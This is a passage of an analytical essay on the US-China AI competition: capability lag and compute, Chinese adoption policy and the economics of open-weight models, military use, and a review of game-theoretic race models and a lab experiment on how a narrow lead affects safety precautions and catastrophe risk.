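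Anthropic thinks the lag will grow if the United States protects its lead in compute. More compute lets developers run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Once AI models do much of the research, the company with the most chips can run the most AI researchers, and each new model improves the next round of research. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months this way.

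With g = 10 in the formula, the 11-fold compute lead that Anthropic hopes for gives a lag of 12.5 months, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. A lag of 24 months would require a hundredfold gap in effective compute. The upper part of the range is therefore plausible only if American algorithms also pull far ahead, or if progress at the frontier is much slower than tenfold a year.

Suppose the American lead in effective compute is sixfold and AI research doubles the frontier's growth from tenfold to twentyfold a year. If Chinese developers still grow tenfold, the gap reaches 24-fold after two years, and the lag rises from nine months to almost 13. If they copy the new methods fast enough to grow twentyfold too, the lag falls to about seven months. The gap in ability would be as large as before, because each month would bring more progress.

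The dispute is largely about whether copying would still work. American companies might keep their best research models to themselves, and Chinese developers would then have nothing to distill. Ideas that AI agents develop inside one company may also leak less than ideas that employees take to their next job. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) suspects in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that recursive self-improvement is becoming an important reason for the renewed American lead.

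There are also reasons to expect followers to keep up. Any product a company sells reveals something about what is possible, and Chinese developers have research tools of their own. In July, K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Faster kernels speed up the experiments that AI research depends on.

Limits unrelated to China could also slow compounding. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of artificial researchers may make slow progress if nobody can divide their work well and combine the results. A sixfold advantage in researchers would then produce much less than a sixfold advantage in progress.

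The public evidence does not settle whether self-sustaining acceleration in AI research is imminent. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, did not consider the companies' published figures strong evidence that it is. He was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on its coding agent was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they found the agent useful, but warned that they might have switched from another OpenAI product. Epoch AI had written in April that the gains from AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

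### What overtaking would require

Neither copying nor distillation can take a developer past the frontier. Chinese developers would need algorithms about six times as efficient as the best American ones, including secret ones, to overtake with a sixth of the compute. Such jumps are rare, and Epoch AI's main example of one that might make up for a tenfold gap in compute is the reasoning model, which OpenAI invented with plenty of compute.

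Staying close makes a breakthrough more valuable. A developer that is three months behind could take the lead with a modest improvement, while one that is a year behind would need a tenfold gain just to catch up. Keeping the lead would be harder, because if the developer published its method, American companies could apply it with far more chips. A lasting lead would therefore probably require secrecy or a steady run of new ideas. To keep their methods secret, several Chinese companies would have to give up some of the openness on which they have built their reputations.

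It is unclear from trend lines whether Chinese models will catch up. In July, scaling01 projected that they would pass American models in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never on Epoch's, where Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Zhipu, the fastest-improving Chinese developer, about 16. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

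A Chinese developer could also overtake the leading American developers if they stopped advancing, for instance because a government ordered a pause. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese developers would advance without new American models to learn from.

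## Adoption: putting AI to use at home, abroad and in the military

A country with slightly weaker models could gain as much from AI as its rival, because the gain depends on how much people use the models as well as on how good the models are. Suppose American models could do 50% of office tasks and Chinese models 45%. If American offices used AI for 30% of the tasks it could do and Chinese offices for 40%, AI would do 15% of office tasks in America and 18% in China.

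A lag of a few months also matters less if organisations take years to change how they work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of the executives' firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will give it a decisive advantage, while China is betting that wide use of cheaper, "good enough" models will matter more.

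China's bet fails where a small difference in ability has a large effect, as it can in long tasks. An AI agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish a 200-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99% per step, that falls to 13%. Having a slightly worse model is also a problem in direct contests. A factory benefits from a decent inspection model even if a foreign competitor has a better one, but a country with the second-best hacking model may find that its opponent has already exploited the flaws it was looking for. Wide adoption also requires enough chips to run the models.

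### China's AI+ policy

China's national plan for AI adoption is called AI+. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It does not explain whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices, which makes it easy for officials to declare success.

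The plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main instruments are:

- national pilot bases, where companies can test AI applications before using them at scale
- government funding and procurement
- shared datasets and computing power
- support for open-source models, including university credit for students who contribute to them
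- more tolerance for trials that fail.

Local governments add subsidies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Data centers there were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, so cheap power had not attracted enough customers.

Plans for particular industries have more concrete targets. The manufacturing plan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 companies as examples for others to copy. It also calls for specialised models for every manufacturing sector. A software plan from October 2026 aims to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 larger software companies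 by 2028, according to *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

Official figures for AI adoption in China vary widely. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited the national planning agency for a penetration rate above 80% in "key industries" and reported more than 30 pilot bases. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Both could be true if the planning agency counts any use of AI anywhere in a production chain, but it gave no definition. The 30% figure is more useful because the official said which companies it covers, though neither figure measures how much work AI does.

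Some of the benefits are real but modest. In one Guangdong factory that Luong describes, AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that many earlier applications never got past the sample-project phase.

### Comparing adoption at home

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

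Before November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked companies only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Willison shows how much the wording matters. Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. That figure reached 41% by October, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new wording could disrupt the series again.

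Payment records give a higher figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in one payments dataset were paying for AI by September. American business adoption could be 25%, 41% or over 50%, depending on the definition. China's 30% covers only larger manufacturers, while America's 25% covers employers of every size, so these figures do not show that China is ahead.

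Microsoft estimated individual AI adoption in the second half of 2025 at 28.3% in the United States and 16.3% in China, though Luong notes that its data on China were weaker. China's rate now looks much higher. The Chinese chatbot Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users, more than a quarter of the population, according to Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of research by Epoch AI.

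The other comparisons come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

| Measure | United States | China | What it counts |
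|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | New factory robots, with or without AI |
| Revenue from AI models, mid-2026 | $105 billion | $10.7 billion | Recent monthly revenue times 12, for OpenAI and Anthropic and for seven Chinese developers |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Excludes Chinese state funds |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | Estimated data center investment in the US, and projected spending by 13 Chinese companies |

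China installed nine times as many robots as the United States, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, so the figure is better evidence that Chinese factories are ready for AI than that they already use it. China is also ahead in humanoid robots. CIW reports that the Chinese company AgiBot has built about 10,000, while American programmes are still in the pilot stage.

The revenue gap exaggerates the difference in use, because Chinese models are cheap. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) puts the typical price of a standard task at $0.04 to $0.50 on a leading Chinese model and $2 to $4 on the most expensive version of Claude. If all American sales were at Claude's top price, ten times the revenue could mean the same number of tasks or fewer. But many American models cost much less, so the United States probably still leads in paid use.

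The private investment figures leave out Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. CIW thinks this brings the two countries considerably closer. Spread evenly, though, that is less than $8 billion a year, and if it were added to China's 2025 total, American investment would still be about 14 times as large, down from 23 times. Chinese investment has since grown quickly. Bianews reports 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) of equity investment in Chinese AI by late August 2026.

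A shortage of compute could limit AI adoption in China more than a shortage of money. Neither country publishes how much of its compute is available for inference. If China used half of its roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents to serve users, it would have one for every 1,000 inhabitants. If American cloud companies used half of theirs, they would have more than 20 for every 1,000 Americans, although they also serve much of the rest of the world. Efficient models help China do more with the chips it has, but putting AI agents to work in every industry, which is the goal of AI+, will take a lot of chips.

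### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong argues that adoption also improves the models, through a digital loop and a physical loop.

In the digital loop, Chinese developers publish cheap or free models, other developers adapt them, and the best adaptations become the starting point for new models. By the end of 2025, developers had published over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. ByteDance adapted a Qwen model to write video captions, and its version became the site's most downloaded model late that year.

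In the physical loop, a factory adapts a small open-weight model to a job such as spotting defects. The factory's cameras then record new examples, which engineers use to improve the model so it can take on harder jobs. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most subtasks in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models can run on modest hardware, so controls on advanced chips do little to slow this loop.

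The weak point in both loops is turning use into better models. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own computers without sending the developer any data. A factory's pictures of scratched car doors will improve its next inspection model but probably do little for a general-purpose one. Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data, and Zhipu's Tang Jie has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Chinese industry could therefore benefit a great deal from AI without much benefit to the companies that build the models.

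Those companies still need money to train the next model, and open release makes it harder to earn. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, twelve competitors were offering the same model. By mid-September, 26 were offering it, eight of them at lower prices. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Zhipu's share fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Zhang also reports an estimate that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

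Chinese developers also keep less of their revenue. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, is about 65%. Bianews gives 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to customers. American developers sell to profitable software and financial companies, while many Chinese customers are manufacturers and wholesalers that benefit less from AI and are less willing to pay for it. This is a difficulty for AI+, which focuses on such industries.

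Investors have covered the shortfall so far, but MiniMax's shares had fallen almost 90% from their peak by October. Rhodium Group expects further expansion to depend on the stock market, because state money is likely to go mostly to chips rather than model developers.

Some evidence suggests Chinese developers can manage financially. Zhipu's annualised revenue grew from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Zhang puts DeepSeek's margin on access to its V4 models at 70% to 80%, well above the company's overall margin. Alibaba and ByteDance can also give models away and earn the money back through cloud services and advertising.

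Another option is to stop publishing the best models, as Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are beginning to do. Moonshot has tried a compromise with Kimi K3. Anyone can download the weights, but companies that sell access to AI models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from K3. It is unclear whether courts would enforce the license, because the law on who owns model weights is unsettled.

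If the best Chinese models became closed, the digital loop would slow down because outside developers could improve only older or smaller models. The change would affect the physical loop less, since factories could keep using the models they already have, which are good enough for many industrial jobs.

### Distribution abroad

American companies lead in finished products, although Chinese companies lead in downloads of open-weight models. Luong reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total Hugging Face downloads in August 2025. That month, American chatbots received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek.

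Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, and counts of website visits leave out people who use a Chinese model inside another company's app. One investor guessed that roughly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models.

*Chinese AI Models* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 46% of the tokens American businesses use. This figure is uncertain because much business use happens under private contracts that outsiders cannot see. The paper also reports that Chinese models are 36 to 55 times cheaper, so even if the 46% figure is right, they would receive only about 2% of what these businesses spend on tokens.

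Price is the most obvious reason to choose a Chinese model. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on Artificial Analysis' index. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and capable enough. Buyers can also alter an open-weight model and run it on their own servers, so they do not depend on a foreign company to keep the service running.

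Customers with harder tasks may find the best American models worth the price. Others avoid Chinese models because of political censorship or security flaws, or because they do not want to send data to servers run by Chinese companies. Customers who run the models themselves do not have to send data to those servers, but the censorship and security flaws remain.

The Trump administration wants American companies to export the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and data centers to models and applications. China exports AI technology too, and JPMorganChase expects these exports to give Beijing influence over technical standards in much of the developing world. But Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips at home, so for now China's strongest AI export is its models, which also run on American hardware. A country could buy an American data center full of Nvidia chips and run Qwen on it,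 which would be a success for both American chip exports and Chinese models.

### Military adoption

Public evidence on military AI shows much more clearly what armed forces buy than how well it works in combat. Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive hacking. Anthropic uses this claim to argue for tighter export controls. China's AI+ policy calls for using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

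The US military began using AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven in 2017. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts show that the department has access to leading models, but not how many units use them or for what.

The country with the best chatbots or the most AI in its factories may not have the most effective military AI, because armed forces also have to connect models to classified data and old equipment, test them, and train people to use them. Anthropic believes a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which depends mostly on the model, but less so for a drone swarm, which also needs aircraft, radios that resist jamming, and tactics.

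Military uses of AI also differ in the hardware they need. A drone has to run a small model on board, so a large lead in data centers may matter less than the ability to build many drones cheaply, which is a strength of China's factories. Planning and intelligence work can use far larger models, which favours the United States.

Access to models also depends on how developers release them. The PLA can install an open-weight Chinese model on a closed network and modify it without the developer's help. The US military needs a company's cooperation to use a closed American model, but it can download open-weight models, including Chinese ones if it accepts the security risk.

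## What race models say about a small lead and safety

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, a smaller lead makes a disaster more likely. Later models give different results because they make different assumptions about what the competitors can see, whether they can react to each other, and what happens if one of them waits. None of these models can predict how China and the United States would behave at parity, but they help identify which facts their behavior would depend on.

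### A leader with a small advantage

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

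A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a safe AI in a rival's hands.
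- It can overtake by being less careful. To make up for its lower capability, it has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.

The follower is indifferent between the two when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

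With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 whether it holds back (0.8 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.8 − 0.4). With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, but it cuts safety because the follower could overtake it.

At exact parity (Δ = 0), each team has a reason to be slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any precautions. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the smallest difference in score decides the race. If being slightly less careful only slightly improved a developer's odds, parity would not have to eliminate all precautions.

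In the formula, halving enmity (e) allows as much extra safety as doubling the lead (Δ). A leader with an advantage of only 0.1 could be completely safe if enmity were 0.1 or less. Two nearly equal countries that could tolerate each other's success might therefore be safer than a clear leader and a follower that could not.

### What the competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when chance determines each team's capability, which can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

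| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams don't know their positions than when they do. A team that knows nothing about its position gains only a little by being less careful, and it adds danger in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks with safety.

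It is less clear whether teams should disclose their capabilities. The winner is reckless only when both teams are weak if each knows only its own capability, but whenever the teams are close in capability if both capabilities are public. Secrecy is safer in the rows with μ = 2, and openness is safer in the top row.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what they learn, so the result does not necessarily mean that China and the United States should avoid finding out how good each other's AI models are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied information in races between countries. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), their central question was how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning is.

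### When shared danger leads to restraint

Competitors that can watch and respond to each other may slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

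The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research. In the simplest case, they face a constant risk of disaster, λ, whenever they are ahead of it. Their choice then depends on two comparisons.

If both firms race, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g than if both pace, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing together is better for both firms if λ is higher than this. But a firm whose rival will race anyway gains more from racing, because the rival's capability grows at top speed either way. Racing adds (1 − g)α to the growth of the firm's profits, so it will slow down alone only if λ is higher than that.

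With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

- If the risk is below 0.5, the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
- Above 1, permanent racing cannot last, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that moves no faster than safety research gives up little speed.

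A lead has a different role here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. When pacing works, a leader close to the safety level holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance together, so restraint is compatible with a tie. But a leader already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would require too great a sacrifice and remain dangerous for most of that time.

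In the middle range, the leader also needs the follower to slow down when it does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a value of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this 1.5% loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's models only at deployment, some months after the rival built them, the rival could race in secret during those months. With g = 0.5, a four-month delay would let it build up a lead worth two months of work at top speed before anyone noticed. In the middle range of risk, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. At low risk it fails whatever the delay, and at high risk it can last despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal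 progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

This differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because here the competitors can respond to what they learn. Information about a close rival only gives a team that chooses once a reason to take more risk. A firm that can respond can also use the information to catch cheating, and the prospect of being caught deters the rival. The contest between China and the United States has already lasted years and gone through many releases, so the model in which competitors can respond seems closer to reality.

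*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, is less encouraging. In its model, firms that stop cannot start again. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

### When shared danger does not deter

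In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI, and the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on the decision. Let V be the value of controlling a safe AI, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and I the cost of deploying. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

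- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the state that waits while its rival deploys.

The cost of a catastrophe, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

For example, let π = 0.5, I = 1, D = 10 and V = 5. A state that deploys first can expect a payoff of −3.5, which is a smaller loss than the −5 it can expect if it waits. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than 12, yet each state prefers to go first as soon as the AI is worth more than 2. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as harmful, the region would stretch from 2 to 102.

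The argument assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect peace. If waiting brought safety with AI too, each state would hold back until V reached 12, and a higher D would deter it more.

Evidence that the AI is more likely to fail could still delay deployment, even though evidence that a failure would be more destructive could not. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the lower end of the region would double from 2 to 4, because a state would be less likely to get the prize.

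The size of the catastrophe also affects the decision if the two states differ in how careful they are. With D = 10, suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Going first then has an extra benefit of 1, which covers the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. Two governments that distrusted each other's safety standards could both reason this way. But if the state thought its rival's AI had a 70% chance of being safe, it would wait unless the prize were worth at least 6.

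Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the problem as a choice between cooperating and racing, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Tan reports that they found mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control of AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their model covers the decision to start a race, whereas the rival in Tan's model is already racing.

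The size of the lead could determine which case applies. If the follower is two years behind, the leader can spend a month making its AI safer without losing the race. If the follower is about to deploy, waiting a month achieves much less. Parity would therefore bring the two countries closer to the situation Tan describes.

Sharing the prize would help. In the example, promising the loser about 45% of the AI's value would close the suicide region, because going first would no longer be worth much more than coming second. This resembles lowering the enmity between the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

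### How much competition speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a race between AI companies. Its model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equally capable labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. They can win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three labs.

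| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model so that three racing labs would reproduce them. The 69 months is a result, and it depends on further assumptions:

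- The compute available doubles every six months.
- Every lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research.
- The prize makes up half of the value at stake.
- The danger ends when the period ends.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the exact numbers.

Racing labs move faster because each counts only a third of the danger its research creates and because arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize. Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger 33 times as much as a common rule would require, and most of that difference comes from the prize.

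One lab cannot do much alone. In the model, if it slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would still spend 35% of their compute on research, down from 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge by American companies that does not limit their speed.

The table gives a rough idea of how much risk an equally good Chinese developer could add. A third lab raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but a fourth raises it by only six. A Chinese developer might therefore add less risk if several American companies were already racing hard. But the fourth lab's effect is small partly because the racing labs have already reached the model's limit on research spending. The labs in the model also share one domestic market, and none starts with a lead.

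In this model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases are much less open than this, because they come after a delay and developers can keep their training methods secret.

### How long a leader can pause

Gan's paper on countries asks how much time a lead gives a country that stops. The follower's progress has two parts. Its own research proceeds at a speed a, and it also picks up a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops at a gap of G, the follower catches up after

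T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

The follower slows down as it gets closer to the leader because there is less left to copy, so a follower six months behind would need more than six months to catch up. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take 12 months. That guess is right only if about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If the share is lower for Chinese developers, the American lead would run out sooner during a pause.

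A 12-month pause by the leader alone would reduce the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% for a pause by both countries. On these numbers, a leader with enough slack can greatly reduce the risk by itself. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them finishes. With a 24-month pause by both, the probability is 7% under that assumption and 79% if each country continues to the end.

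Compute matters separately from the gap between models. Even if both countries stop improving their models, they can keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumed its research would progress faster. After a one-year pause, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6, and after two years it falls to 5.7. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Parity in compute could therefore remove most of the leader's slack even if the gap between models stayed the same.

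Less slack makes an agreement to pause harder to sustain. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, and a payoff of 3.2 to a country that cheats successfully. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own research and both end up racing. If the probability of timely discovery is p, a cheater's expected payoff is 3.2(1 − p) + p, which is no better than the 2.5 from keeping to the pause once p reaches about 32%.

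If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, which is 0.032 a month if the other country has 12 months to react and 0.087 if it has 4.4 months. Gan assumes that monitoring is so costly that neither country would accept a rate above 0.056 a month. An agreement could then work only if the window is at least about 6.9 months, so 12 months would be long enough but 4.4 months would not.

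If two countries have equally good models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement between them could hold only if a small lead was not decisive. Under one set of payoffs and monitoring costs, a cheater would have to get at least 6.9 months ahead before the lead settled the contest. Those inputs are invented, so the 6.9 months is only an illustration.

### An experiment with human players

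In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple technology race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned slightly more money immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won £2, and tied players split the prize.

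Depending on the group, a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing all earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players could see each other's choices, progress and risk.

The results did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The increase over the other groups was statistically significant but fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

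The clearest other pattern was that players responded to each other. If the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen safe, each step of extra lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in a very similar one. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

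The design also makes the effect of falling behind hard to isolate. Players could get ahead only by choosing the unsafe option more often than their opponents, so the player behind had always been the more careful one. A better test would give some players a head start at random. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to take risks, since only a winner could suffer a setback. And a setback never hurt the other player, whereas the models of AI catastrophe are mostly about harm that everyone shares.

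The experiment involved small sums of money and people with no responsibility for a company or country. It is therefore modest evidence that carelessness can spread between competitors who watch each other, and very weak evidence that falling behind causes carelessness.

### A leader with no slack and a follower tempted to gamble

A narrowing gap gives the leader less time to spend on safety before its rival catches up. But it may also make the follower less desperate, because the follower no longer needs to gamble recklessly to have a chance of winning.

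In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close follower forces the leader to be careless when both teams' capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the greatest risks. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6. However, a weak team's low safety matters only if that team wins, which happens only if the other team is even weaker.

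That last point may be too reassuring, because a follower could cause a catastrophe without winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm. Neither model allows for an accident at a developer that is a year behind but already has a dangerous system. Gan's paper on countries does allow for one, and it assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

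In that model, two of the domestic safety rules that Gan tested lowered the probability of a catastrophe in the leading country but raised it for the world. They slowed the leader late in the race, when a follower that caught up would have a very capable but less safe system. A rule that makes sense for a country with a secure lead could therefore do harm if a careless rival is close behind.

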